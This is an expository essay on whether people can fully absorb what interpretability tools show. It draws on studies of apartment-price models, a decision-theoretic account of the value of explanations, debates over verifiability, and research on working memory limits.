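# Can people fully absorb what interpretability tools tell them? The assumption and the evidence on human limits

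## What it would mean to absorb an explanation perfectly

Interpretability researchers try to work out how AI models arrive at their outputs. Their methods produce material such as highlighted words, rankings of influential inputs and diagrams of a network's internal computations. A person usually then uses this material to decide something, such as whether to trust a prediction or what to fix in a model. The material helps only as far as the person absorbs it, and people have limited memory, attention and patience.

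An experiment on apartment prices makes a convenient starting case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked people online to price apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a model. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number (its coefficient) and adds up the results. Some participants saw all eight coefficients on the screen. One of the apartments, which the researchers made up for the test, squeezed three bathrooms and a single bedroom into 726 square feet. The model reaches its price like this:

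| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 3 | +$350,000 | +$1,050,000 |
| Square feet | 726 | +$1,000 | +$726,000 |
| Bedrooms | 1 | +$90,000 | +$90,000 |
| Total rooms | 4 | −$25,000 | −$100,000 |
| Days on the market | 17 | −$200 | −$3,400 |
| Maintenance fee | $444 | −$110 per $1 | −$48,840 |
| Miles from the subway | 0.121 | +$100,000 | +$12,100 |
| Miles from a school | 0.101 | +$100,000 | +$10,100 |
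| Fixed adjustment | | | −$260,000 |
| Predicted price | | | $1,475,960 |

(The six smaller coefficients come from working backwards from the predictions in the paper's appendix.) Participants saw the price rounded to $1.5 million.

Everything above the bottom line counts as an explanation, which is information a person gets, beyond the output itself, about how or why a model produced that output. The right-hand column is also a simple feature attribution, because it gives each input a score for how much it pushed the prediction up or down. These scores come directly from the formula in a linear model, but they have to be estimated for a large neural network. Common methods such as LIME and SHAP do this by using a simpler model to approximate the network around the case in question.

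Participants who could see the coefficients had a clear model. Others got the same apartment and the same $1.5 million prediction with the coefficients hidden, which made theirs a black-box model. Before revealing the prediction, the researchers asked everyone to guess it. This is simulation, a standard test of whether somebody understands a model. Each participant then estimated what the apartment would sell for. That estimate should differ from the model's, because the model adds $350,000 for the third bathroom just as it does for the first, however few bedrooms there are. Accepting the $1.5 million anyway would be overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

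The participant with the clear model can see all the information she needs to catch the mistake, so we would naturally expect her to catch it more often than someone who sees only the price.

### The assumption, step by step

That expectation assumes that a reader takes in everything relevant in a correct explanation and then makes the best decision it allows. This assumption can be called perfect internalisation. For the apartment, the participant would have to do five things.

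1. Read the explanation. She looks at the coefficients, including the one for bathrooms, and doesn't skip to the price.
2. Hold its parts in mind and combine them. The bathroom coefficient looks harmless alone. She has to put it together with the three bathrooms and the one bedroom to see that bathrooms account for about 70% of the price.
3. Infer only what it supports. The coefficient for total rooms is negative, but it doesn't follow that knocking down a wall would add $25,000 to the value. The number corrects for the overlap between total rooms and the counts of bedrooms and bathrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues themselves suspected that some people would find it confusing or take it for an error.
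4. Weigh it correctly against other evidence. She has already seen the model's prices for ten apartments next to the actual sale prices, and she knows something about homes. She has to judge how much a decent record on ordinary apartments is worth for this odd one.
5. Act on the result. Having concluded that the model's price is too high, she names a lower one, and lower by about the right amount.

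A person can manage some of these and fail at others. In the apartment experiments, the people who were best at simulating the model were no better at pricing. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists using interpretability tools and found that few could describe the displays accurately, which is a failure of reading or inference. But participants also leaned towards deploying a model after noticing something suspicious about it, so in that case they took in the information but didn't act on it.

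Readers have to weigh an explanation themselves. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) imagine a doctor whose diagnostic software lists the symptoms that mattered most to its prediction. The list can be correct and still omit that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, or that the model saw few patients of this kind in training. The doctor has to supply those facts and decide how much they should count.

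User tests differ in how much of this sequence they cover. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people and sorted the measurements by what the person had to get right. In some tests, people had to understand the model's behaviour, which included simulating it, saying what it would predict if an input changed, or identifying which feature influenced it most. In others, they had to find the true answer to the task, which researchers measure by the accuracy of the person and the model together. In the rest, they had to recognise when the model was wrong, which researchers usually measure by checking whether people follow the model when it is right and reject its answer when it is wrong. (If there are only two possible answers and people can see the model's prediction, knowing that the model is wrong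 amounts to knowing the true answer.) Chen and colleagues knew of no quantitative measure of people's behaviour that fell outside these three categories.

A good simulation score is therefore some evidence that people can read, combine and infer from what an explanation tells them, but very little evidence that they can weigh it or act on it, since test-takers don't have to decide whether the model should be believed.

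### Faithful is not the same as usable

People tend to conflate two questions when they ask whether an explanation is good. The first is whether it is faithful, meaning it correctly describes what the model does. The second is whether a reader can use it if it is faithful.

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, and does not depend on the reader. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish two grades. Behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation to yield the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the steps of the explanation to match the steps inside the model. The apartment experiment illustrates the difference. The researchers also built a model that uses only bathrooms and square footage, and it prices the three-bathroom apartment at $1,516,000, which again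 rounds to $1.5 million. Explaining the eight-feature model with this shorter formula would get the rounded price right for this apartment but the mechanism wrong.

The full list of coefficients passes both tests because, for a linear model, the list is the mechanism. That doesn't show whether a participant can use it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, call understandability "orthogonal to faithfulness", meaning that an explanation may describe a model accurately and still be unusable. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, describe faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. The note "this model overprices apartments with surplus bathrooms" illustrates why faithfulness may not be necessary. It leaves out nearly everything the model does, but it might help the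 participant more than the eight coefficients would.

Fully understanding a faithful explanation also doesn't guarantee a better decision. Chen and colleagues give the example of an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. A tool highlights the word "basketball" in a text that the model has labelled as sports. The alien can learn that the model connects that string of symbols with that label, but not whether the model is right to do so, because the alien knows nothing about basketball.

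When explanations fail to help people in an experiment, the explanations may have been wrong, or they may have been right and people may have failed to use them. Evidence about human limits concerns the second possibility, and it is clearest in cases like the apartment model, where everything on the screen is true.

### Where the assumption turns up

Some researchers set up a method or a proof as if people absorb explanations perfectly, though hardly anyone asserts this. Chen and colleagues point to work on transparent models, such as short lists of rules or generalised linear models (a family that includes the apartment regression). They write that this work assumes "humans can fully comprehend a certain class of models". If that holds, a researcher only has to build a model of the right class for people to understand it.

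They acknowledge that their own mathematics needs a similar assumption. They prove that when a model's prediction is hidden, an explanation derived from the model can improve a person's understanding of what the model will predict. This result is an upper bound on how much understanding could improve if people rationally processed whatever information they had, and real people may fall anywhere below it.

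Economic theory makes the same assumption more formally. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) models a decision-maker who gets advice from an AI system and revises her beliefs by standard Bayesian updating, so each piece of evidence shifts her probabilities by exactly the amount probability theory prescribes. The paper acknowledges this assumption and sketches how to relax it, for instance by letting her overestimate her comprehension. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defines interpretability for a "bounded formal user", an entity with a fixed vocabulary and a rule that gives each symbol a meaning. In its example, a user who judges an object small to degree 0.3 and round to degree 0.9 evaluates "small and round" as the product, 0.27. The bound limits which expressions the user can interpret, but the example doesn't allow for a user who understands both words and loses track of one.

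The assumption is less visible in software. Kaur, Adar and colleagues observe that designers build interpretability tools to present information without context, but people rarely take it in that way. In one of their scenarios, a social media user learns that a platform removed her post because of its content type, its topic, her previously flagged posts and her predicted political affiliation. She focuses on the affiliation and doesn't consider the other reasons. The scenario is invented, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show how a reader can absorb only one part of a four-part explanation. According to Orgad and colleagues, researchers often evaluate interpretability methods by comparing them only with each other or by relying on an intuitive notion of "understanding", and neither practice would reveal what a reader missed.

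Mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the causal steps inside a neural network, depends on a related but weaker idea that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. They offer it as an unproven conjecture that the field needs, because a network might rely on "alien concepts" that cannot be translated into human terms. Even the strong form assumes sufficient time, concise explanations, memory aids and other cognitive tools, so it could be true and an engineer with only an afternoon could still understand almost nothing.

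### A fair use for it, and how to test it

There are still decent reasons to assume a perfect reader. A proof needs a definite reader, and a perfect one is easier to specify than real audiences. Orgad and colleagues list developers, deployment engineers, domain experts, end users and policymakers, each of whom needs a different sort of output. The perfect reader also sets an upper limit on performance. If even a perfect reader could not make better decisions with the available information, displaying it more clearly won't enable real people to do so. Guo and colleagues calculate this limit as a rational benchmark, the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant probabilities and uses the available information perfectly, and compare people's actual performance with it. The idealisation does no harm there because the benchmark isn't treated as a prediction of how people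 will perform. It becomes a problem when someone shows that an explanation is faithful and then claims, without further evidence, that it will make people safer or better informed.

Surely no one internalises an explanation perfectly in the literal sense. Experiments can measure how much is lost and at which step, but the results need careful interpretation. If a study finds that explanations did not improve decisions, they may have contained nothing relevant, or nothing the participants didn't already know, in which case a perfect reader would not have improved either. Even a shortfall against the rational benchmark is ambiguous. The benchmark is the performance of someone who knows all the probabilities, so participants may fall short because they don't know them, rather than because they failed to absorb the explanation.

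Comparing groups of people avoids much of this difficulty. A perfect reader can disregard information that doesn't help her, so correct extra information should never make her decisions worse on average. When it does make people's decisions worse, they must have failed to take in the information or use it properly. This happened when participants who saw the apartment model's coefficients corrected its worst error less than those who didn't. Restating a fact already on display should not change a perfect reader's answer either, so if people's answers change, they had probably overlooked the fact. Kaur, Adar and colleagues propose that the order in which people see explanations changes what they understand, which could not happen to someone who absorbed all of them.

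The main rival to the assumption is bounded rationality, the view that people decide with limited time, memory and capacity for calculation. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, propose it as the reason practitioners use interpretability tools inadequately. On this view, who is reading should matter a good deal. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, interviewed and observed 23 data scientists and found that novices used the tools out of curiosity, while experts used them more cautiously and with efficiency in mind. This difference alone doesn't contradict perfect internalisation, because two perfect readers with different background knowledge could reasonably reach different conclusions from the same display. But the assumption would be wrong if the experts, in their hurry, missed something on the display that should have changed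 their minds.

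## What an ideally rational user would gain from an explanation

To measure how much of an explanation people fail to absorb, we need to know how much an ideally rational user would gain from it. Guo and colleagues calculate this with statistical decision theory, which treats any use of an explanation as a choice under uncertainty. They find that such a user would gain nothing from the explanations that researchers study most.

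### Scoring an ideal decision-maker

Every decision in this framework depends on a state, a fact the user doesn't know when she decides. In one example, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy, and the state is whether the patient has the disease. A utility function $u(a,s)$ gives a score to each action $a$ in each state $s$. Ordering the biopsy scores 0 if the patient has the disease and −100 if not, and holding off scores −10 either way. The signal $v$ is everything the doctor sees before choosing, which in this example is the patient's details, a model's prediction and an explanation of that prediction.

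The ideal user knows how often each signal occurs together with each state, written $p(v,s)$. When she sees a particular signal, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$p(s\mid v)=\frac{p(v,s)}{\sum_{s'}p(v,s')}$$

She works out the share of cases that would look like this one in which the patient is ill, then picks the action with the highest expected score. If the probability of disease is $q$, the biopsy has an expected score of $-100(1-q)$, which is higher than −10 only when $q$ is above 0.9.

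Her average score over all the signals she might see is the rational benchmark:

$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid v]\right]$$

Nobody with the same signals can do better on average. The no-information baseline is the score of an ideal user who knows how common the disease is but sees nothing about the individual patient, and so has to do the same thing every time:

$$R_\varnothing=\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)]$$

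The difference, $R_V-R_\varnothing$, is the value of the information in the signal. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the same definition and warns that people may gain less than this, because they can misread the signal or give it the wrong weight.

Information has value in this sense only if it changes which action is best. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) applies this point to human expertise and measures the value of an expert's input as the loss from sticking with the old action after beliefs have changed. Suppose new evidence raises the doctor's probability of disease from 0.3 to 0.6. She has learned a lot, but she should still hold off on the biopsy, so the evidence has no value for this decision. A smaller shift, from 0.85 to 0.95, makes the biopsy the better choice and improves her expected score from −10 to −5.

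The benchmark also measures a decision against what the user could have known at the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor looking at a photograph of a skin condition whose features usually indicate melanoma. Acting on a diagnosis of melanoma can be the right decision even if the patient turns out to have psoriasis.

### Why a perfect reader gains nothing

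Call the model's inputs $X$, its prediction $\hat Y$ and the explanation $Z$. Most explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, take an input and a prediction and compute an explanation from them. Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues says that for any such method,

$$R_{X,\hat Y,Z}=R_{X,\hat Y}$$

So an ideal user who already has the inputs and the prediction scores exactly the same with the explanation as without it.

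The proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953. If you can produce signal B from signal A without learning anything more about the state, B is called a garbling of A. Signal A is then at least as useful as B for every decision, because someone who has A could produce B and do whatever the owner of B would have done.

An ideally rational user who has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation method is a fixed procedure and she can compute its output from what she already has. The explanation can't hurt her either, since she can ignore it, so her score is the same with or without it. By the same reasoning, the prediction adds nothing to the inputs, since the model computed it from them. Random noise in the explanation method doesn't change this as long as the noise is unrelated to the truth.

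Giving someone this kind of explanation therefore only makes sense if she is not an ideal user. This makes perfect internalisation a rather odd assumption, because it requires a user who can absorb the explanation perfectly but not the inputs. Such a user could exist if the explanation were much simpler than the inputs, for example if it were three highlighted words from a 40-page file.

### Two warning lights

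Imagine an inspector who has to say whether a machine is faulty, when there is a 50% chance that it is. The machine has two warning lights. A small switch on the panel determines which light the fault sensor controls, and the two positions are equally common. The connected light matches the machine's condition 90% of the time. The other light goes on and off at random, so it is right half the time.

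An ideal inspector reads the switch, looks at the connected light and is right 90% of the time. If a tool draws a box around the connected light, she is still right 90% of the time, because she already knew from the switch where to look.

Suppose an inspector only ever checks the first light. It is connected in half the cases, so her accuracy is $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.7$. If the tool boxes the connected light and she checks that one, her accuracy rises to 0.9. The box adds no information to what was already on the panel, but it helps her because she wasn't using that information.

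| Inspector | Accuracy without the box | Accuracy with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Checks only one light | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Copies a model that reads the switch | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The last row adds a model that reads the switch and reports what the connected light shows. An inspector who copies its answer gets 0.9 without looking at the panel. The box can now help only by exposing the model's errors, which it can't do here because nothing on the panel indicates when the connected light is wrong.

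An explanation could help if the model were worse. Suppose the model always relies on the first light and is therefore right only 70% of the time. An inspector who sees the box around the first light and checks the switch will find that the model used the wrong light in half the cases. She can then read the other light in those cases and get back to 90% accuracy. Simply reversing the model's answer wouldn't be enough, because the wrong light is random and so is right half the time.

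The example also shows a problem with the usual definition of overreliance. An inspector who copies the better model accepts a wrong answer in one case out of ten, which counts as overreliance even though an ideal inspector would do the same. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects to the definition for this reason and prefers to call reliance appropriate when the user could expect the model to do better than she would, whether or not the model turns out to be right.

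### Three ways to value an explanation

Since the ideal user gets nothing from the explanation itself, Guo and colleagues ask how much she gets from the inputs, which an explanation might help a real person to use. They call this the theoretical value of an explanation:

$$\Delta_{\text{theory}}=R_X-R_\varnothing$$

For the warning lights, the theoretical value is $0.9-0.5=0.4$. A task with a small theoretical value is a bad test of explanations, since even someone who used the inputs perfectly would hardly beat a fixed guess.

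The human-complementary value allows for what people already know. The researchers collect people's unaided predictions, $\hat Y^H$, and calculate how much an ideal user who had those predictions would gain from seeing the inputs as well:

$$\Delta_{\text{compl}}=R_{\hat Y^H,X}-R_{\hat Y^H}$$

The inspector who checks only the first light already gets 0.7, so this value is $0.9-0.7=0.2$. If the value is small, people have extracted most of what the inputs contain, and an explanation can add little.

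The behavioural value comes from an experiment. It is the average score of people who get the explanation minus the average score of people who get everything except the explanation:

$$\Delta_{\text{behav}}=B-B_{\neg Z}$$

Both groups see the model's prediction, so the box has zero behavioural value for an inspector who just copies a good model. If the other two values are large and this one is small, the box contained useful information that people failed to extract. For that case, Jessica Hullman suggests in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that the explanation be redesigned or people be trained to use it. She recommends checking the two calculated values before paying for an experiment.

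Unlike the theoretical value, the behavioural value can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretical value when people start out worse than the no-information baseline. An inspector who checks only the first lamp and thinks a lit lamp means the machine is fine would be right 30% of the time. An explanation that corrected both mistakes would raise her to 90%, a gain of 0.6 on a task with a theoretical value of 0.4.

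Guo and colleagues illustrate the first two values with an agent who estimates house prices from the year built, the number of bedrooms and the building material. Knowing these three features reduces an ideal user's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If she already has the human estimates, the reduction is only 9 points, because the estimates largely reflect the same features. This second figure relies on the assumption that people's predictions reveal everything they know, which seems doubtful when the prediction is only a yes or no. A doctor who is barely sure and one who is certain would give the same answer, so the calculation would overstate how much they could still learn from the inputs.

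The benchmark is hard to estimate for images and text. If a data set contains each X-ray once, an ideal user who has learned the data set knows the outcome for every image, so the benchmark is a perfect score and therefore uninformative. Guo and colleagues address this by grouping similar cases until the benchmark performs about equally well on two separate portions of the data. But participants must then see the grouped versions too, because the original images contain more information than the benchmark uses, and participants who saw them could legitimately beat it.

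Researchers may also disagree about the scores, for instance about how bad an unnecessary biopsy is. For yes-or-no states, this is a disagreement about the probability at which the user should switch from one action to the other, which was 0.9 in the biopsy example. They can calculate the theoretical value for every possible switching point and report the smallest.

### Two kinds of imperfect user

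Guo and colleagues describe two sorts of user whom an explanation could help. One is the misinformed user, who has trouble forming beliefs. She perceives a blurred version of the inputs, so her probabilities are less accurate than the inputs would allow. (In the theory of rational inattention, people choose how much blur to accept.) An explanation helps her if working out the right probabilities from it takes less effort than working them out from the raw inputs. Guo and colleagues think that people who present explanations implicitly assume that it does. This assumption is clearly true of a box around one light, but less clearly true of a table of eight coefficients.

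A misoptimising user has the right probabilities and picks better actions more often than worse ones, but she sometimes picks a worse one because she is short of time or can't do the calculation. For example, a doctor might know that the probability of disease is 0.95 and still occasionally hold off on the biopsy. An explanation can help the user judge whether the model's prediction is right, so that she follows it when it probably is and depends less on her own erratic choices. She can check whether the highlighted features are the ones she would have considered important, although a model can use sensible features and still get the answer wrong.

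### Where the result stops applying

Proposition 1 assumes that the user sees everything the model sees. Put the switch inside a locked cabinet, and even an ideal inspector has only the two lights to go on. They agree half the time, and then she is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, she can only guess, so her overall accuracy is 0.7. A box around the connected light now tells her the position of the switch, and she rises to 0.9. Explanations can therefore be worth something to a perfectly rational person if they reveal inputs she has no access to. (If she also sees the prediction of a model that reads the switch, she can just copy it, and the box is again worth nothing.)

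The proposition still holds in the opposite case, where the user knows things the model doesn't, because she can work out the explanation from what she sees. But her private information makes the model's output less trustworthy for her. Hullman and colleagues point out that even a well-calibrated probability (one that matches how often the event happens) is right only given the model's inputs. In the worst case, her private information settles the question and the model's inputs are irrelevant, so she would throw away everything she knows by following the model. If she has no private information and the model is well trained, the researchers expect automation to give the best decisions. An organisation might still want a human to decide for liability reasons, and it would then need to get her to trust the model.

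The ideal user also knows all the probabilities, which no real user does. A rational person who didn't know them could learn a great deal from being told. Hullman and colleagues show that the most useful thing to tell her is the probability of each state given the signal, because that is all she needs to choose the best action. Telling her "This machine is 90% likely to be faulty" would help her more than any diagram of how the model reached its answer. Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count this kind of information as explanation. The blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) similarly argues that researchers must give participants the information a rational agent would need before attributing poor decisions to bias.

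Finally, the utility function may leave out things that people reasonably care about. A reader commenting on Hullman's post imagines an AI counsellor that correctly predicts that a student would regret majoring in physics, and explains that the physics department mistreats women. Some students might enrol out of indignation after hearing this. They would score worse on the regret measure, but it would be strange to conclude that they were better off not knowing. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers specify the decision problem wrongly.

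### Users who know too little

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a very different sort of user. They draw causal diagrams, in which arrows show which variables influence which others, and use a standard rule called d-separation to determine which variables are independent. In their diagram, the explanation comes from the model alone. Once a person has the inputs and the model's prediction, the explanation is independent of the true answer, so she can't learn anything more from it about the truth or about whether the model is wrong. This assumes that the model contains no better answer than its prediction.

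They conclude that explanations cannot improve decisions in such cases unless we assume something about the user's own knowledge of the task, which they call intuition. Their text-sorting alien has none, so her best policy is to copy the model. An explanation is useless to her because she has nothing to compare it with, and it is redundant for the ideal user. The people who can benefit are between these extremes, knowing something relevant that they wouldn't have used, or used properly, without the explanation.

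Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of knowledge that an explanation might activate. A person may know which inputs are relevant, and become suspicious when a model predicts reoffending from race. Or she may know how an input should affect the answer, and notice when a model predicts more crime from more education. An explanation may also teach her something new. One model for spotting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The cue makes sense because paid writers had invented the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who make up a stay tend not to mention particular streets or neighbourhoods.

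Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people, who guessed from someone's age and education whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Everyone saw a model's prediction and an explanation showing which feature had mattered most. For 106 of the participants, the researchers replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B", which left them little to reason with. These participants agreed with the model 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who saw the real names. The researchers call this over-reliance, but by their own argument, a person without relevant knowledge can do no better than copy the model.

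A second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation among the 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the model made the prediction they would expect and the explanation attributed it to education, they agreed with the model 90.71% of the time. When the explanation attributed the same prediction to age, they agreed 83.57% of the time. Only the explanation changed, so it must have caused the difference of about seven points. This is decent evidence that people check explanations against what they already believe. But the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether this checking led to better decisions.

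### Must an explanation let people check the answer?

Fok and Weld are more pessimistic. They argue that explanations help people decide individual cases only to the extent that people can use them to verify the model's answer. In their example, software says that there is a way through a maze and highlights the path. Finding a path is slow, but following one with your finger is quick. They compare this to NP-complete problems, where a proposed solution is much easier to check than to find. A highlighted path that runs into a wall doesn't prove the software's answer wrong, since there may be another way through. They expect that highlighting only 90% of the path would still save enough effort to help.

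Feature attributions rarely allow this sort of check. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that praises the special effects and then calls the film terrible. A model classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are a plausible reason for the wrong answer, so they may well reassure the reader. A model can also give a correct answer for a bad reason, and a reader who notices this may reject the answer. A more careful reader still has to solve the problem from scratch.

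As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies and ask whether the person and the model together did better than either alone. In five tasks, the explanation let the person verify the model's prediction, and the pair did better in all five. In the other 24, the pair did better in only three, and in those three, showing the prediction with a confidence score worked as well as the explanation. The split is very clean, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves, using studies whose results were already published, so I would treat their claim as a good hypothesis that fits the data rather than one that has been tested.

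Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help a user without directly telling her anything about the state. Whether it helps depends on how well her own knowledge fits with what the explanation shows, and on how she falls short of rationality. On their account, only a user who knows nothing about the task needs an explanation that directly informs her about the truth, such as by giving the probability that the prediction is correct. They equate directly conveying such information with verifiability.

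That reading of the maze doesn't seem quite right. The highlighted path adds no information to the maze, and an ideal user could find it without help. The path helps by reducing the work, which is also how an explanation helps Guo and colleagues' misinformed user. Verification looks like an especially effective case of their theory rather than an exception to it.

The two sides also define help differently. Fok and Weld want the person and model together to outperform both the person and the model, while behavioural value counts any improvement over what people do with the prediction alone. Suppose an inspector distrusts a good model, ignores its prediction and gets 0.7 by checking the first light. If a box leads her to check the connected light instead, she gets 0.9, so the behavioural value is 0.2, but she has only matched the model. Fok and Weld acknowledge that studies have found such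 improvements, and suspect that the explanations may just have led people to trust a model that was better than they were.

They also partly agree with Chen and colleagues. If a model diagnoses lung cancer but highlights something outside the lung, a doctor's knowledge can expose the mistake. But they think such blatant errors are rare, and that intuition hasn't been enough on most tasks. They limit their claim to individual decisions, and allow that explanations may be more useful for debugging or auditing a model.

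In a more recent and direct test of verification, *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates saw a language model's answers to competition maths problems and judged whether each was correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Each student made eight judgements per condition, so the gap is about four judgements out of 152 and is best treated as no difference. Language models acting as judges behaved more like the imperfect users described above. When they had to respond immediately, seeing the reasoning raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. When they could think briefly first, they scored 85.0% without seeing it, so the reasoning had mostly replaced work they could have done themselves.

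Zhu and colleagues also found that more accurate models did not give justifications that made errors easier to catch. Before a small model was trained on human preferences, its justifications let the judges catch 71.7% of the wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that they had accepted without a justification. After the training, the figure fell to 60.2%. Rewriting the justifications in a different style didn't help, and neither did adding expressions of confidence. The two methods that worked both used information from outside the original response. For maths, the researchers compared the response with other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions they used an external fact-check.

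## The limits of working memory and attention

The ideal decision-maker in the rational benchmark can consider every number on the screen at once, but real people have to use working memory, the small store in which they hold and manipulate information while thinking. You use it to multiply 17 by 6 in your head, and a participant in the apartment experiment uses it to remember the three bathrooms while she looks for the number of bedrooms. Psychologists have been measuring its capacity since the 1950s and still disagree about it, but most estimates lie between three and seven items.

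### Seven, four or one

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested a limit of seven. He had noticed that people can immediately repeat back about seven items and can tell apart about six or seven categories when they judge stimuli one at a time. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) point out in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* that he wasn't sure the match was more than a coincidence. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed a much larger body of experiments and put the limit at about four. He argued that higher estimates come from tasks that give people time to rehearse or group the items.

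Much of the evidence for four comes from a task with coloured squares. A participant briefly sees $N$ squares, then a blank screen, then the squares again, and has to say whether one marked square has changed colour. Suppose she remembers $k$ of them. The marked square is one of these with probability $k/N$, in which case she answers correctly. Otherwise she guesses, and says "changed" with some probability $g$. Her rate of hits (spotting a real change) and her rate of correct rejections (recognising that nothing changed) are

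$$p(H)=\frac{k}{N}+\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)g,\qquad p(CR)=\frac{k}{N}+\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)(1-g)$$

Adding the two removes the guessing rate and gives Cowan's formula:

$$k=N\,\bigl(p(H)+p(CR)-1\bigr)$$

Someone who sees eight squares, spots 70% of the changes and correctly identifies 80% of the unchanged squares has a capacity of $8\times(0.7+0.8-1)=4$. Young adults usually average between 3 and 4, although a few experiments have found averages between 5 and 6. The formula unrealistically assumes that attention never lapses, and newer methods estimate lapses separately.

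Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Juan Pascual-Leone, who favours a limit of seven, objected that Cowan counts the things people remember but not the procedures they have to keep active to use them. Morra and colleagues tested this with a second task. Participants learned to press a different key for each of nine visual features, such as red or square. They then saw figures that combined several features and had to press the key for each one. The estimated capacity was about one unit higher than with briefly shown squares. The researchers concluded that both tasks use the same capacity, and that in the squares task the procedure takes up one unit of it. If that is right, a person working through an unfamiliar kind of explanation has slightly less capacity for its content, because she also has to remember how to read it.

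Researchers also dispute whether working memory has a fixed number of slots. Some think people instead spread a shared resource over everything they are trying to remember, so each extra item makes the others less precise. If memory has four slots, a reader would know some of the apartment model's eight coefficients exactly and the others not at all. If it is a shared resource, the reader might remember all eight roughly, for instance that a bathroom adds a few hundred thousand dollars.

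Brian McElree has argued that people can attend to only one item at a time. In *The focus of attention in working memory* (2013), Oberauer describes an experiment that seems to support this. People memorised four digits in four colours, then applied operations such as "+3" to the digit of a given colour. They were faster when two operations in a row used the same digit, as if switching to another digit took time. In Oberauer's own theory, people keep roughly four items directly accessible, and a narrower focus selects the one they need next. He thinks the limit of roughly four comes from interference between bindings, the temporary links that record which item goes where, rather than from a fixed number of places. Someone reading a table of coefficients needs many such links, because each number is useless without the feature it belongs to.

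According to all of these theories, a participant can't hold the exact values of all eight of the apartment model's coefficients in mind at once. But she may not need to if she can deal with them one at a time.

### Variables that have to be considered together

Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, studied problems that people can't deal with one piece at a time. They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science who had experience with the kind of data in the experiment. Each problem showed a bar graph of invented data about an everyday topic, and participants had to choose the wording that made a description match the graph.

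The graphs showed statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. In one example of a two-way interaction, people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. The interaction would be three-way if icing changed how much stronger the preference was, and four-way if the effect of icing depended on yet another variable. Each variable had two values, so the number of bars doubled with each added variable, from four for a two-way interaction to 32 for a five-way.

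More bars would make a problem harder even if the reasoning were equally simple, so the researchers matched the number of bars in the problems they compared. Both a three-way interaction and a pair of two-way interactions take eight bars, so they compared those, and they compared a four-way interaction with a pair of three-way interactions. They also kept the amount of text about the same.

Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and participants did no better than chance on the five-way interaction. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the most people can process at once. The exact number comes from 30 people and one type of problem, so it could easily differ for other people or problems. But these participants were better prepared than most users of an interpretability tool would be, and neither inexperience nor the amount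 of material seems to explain why they did so badly.

Halford and his co-authors had explained the reasoning behind this approach in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, a reply to critics of their earlier work. They argued that the burden of a task depends on its most complex single step, not on the total amount of information in the task. People normally keep each step small by splitting a problem up, but they can't do this when pieces of information change each other's meaning. For example, among three people, "John is smarter than Stan" puts John first or second, and "Tom is smarter than John" puts him second or third. Only someone who considers both statements together can tell that John is second.

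The apartment model is easy to split into steps. A participant can multiply the number of bathrooms by its coefficient, write down the result, do the same for square feet and add the two. She never has to think about more than three numbers at once, and with enough patience she could work through 80 coefficients the same way. A model is harder to split up if the value of an extra bathroom depends on the number of bedrooms, and that dependence differs between large and small apartments and changes again with distance from the subway. Such a model has only four variables, but an extra bathroom no longer has a single value, and following an explanation of it takes the reader to the limit that Halford and colleagues found.

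Noticing that the model overprices the unusual apartment takes much less than that, because the participant only has to compare the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms. If the eight coefficients overloaded people in that experiment, they probably did so by drawing attention away from the two that mattered, not because the reasoning was too complex.

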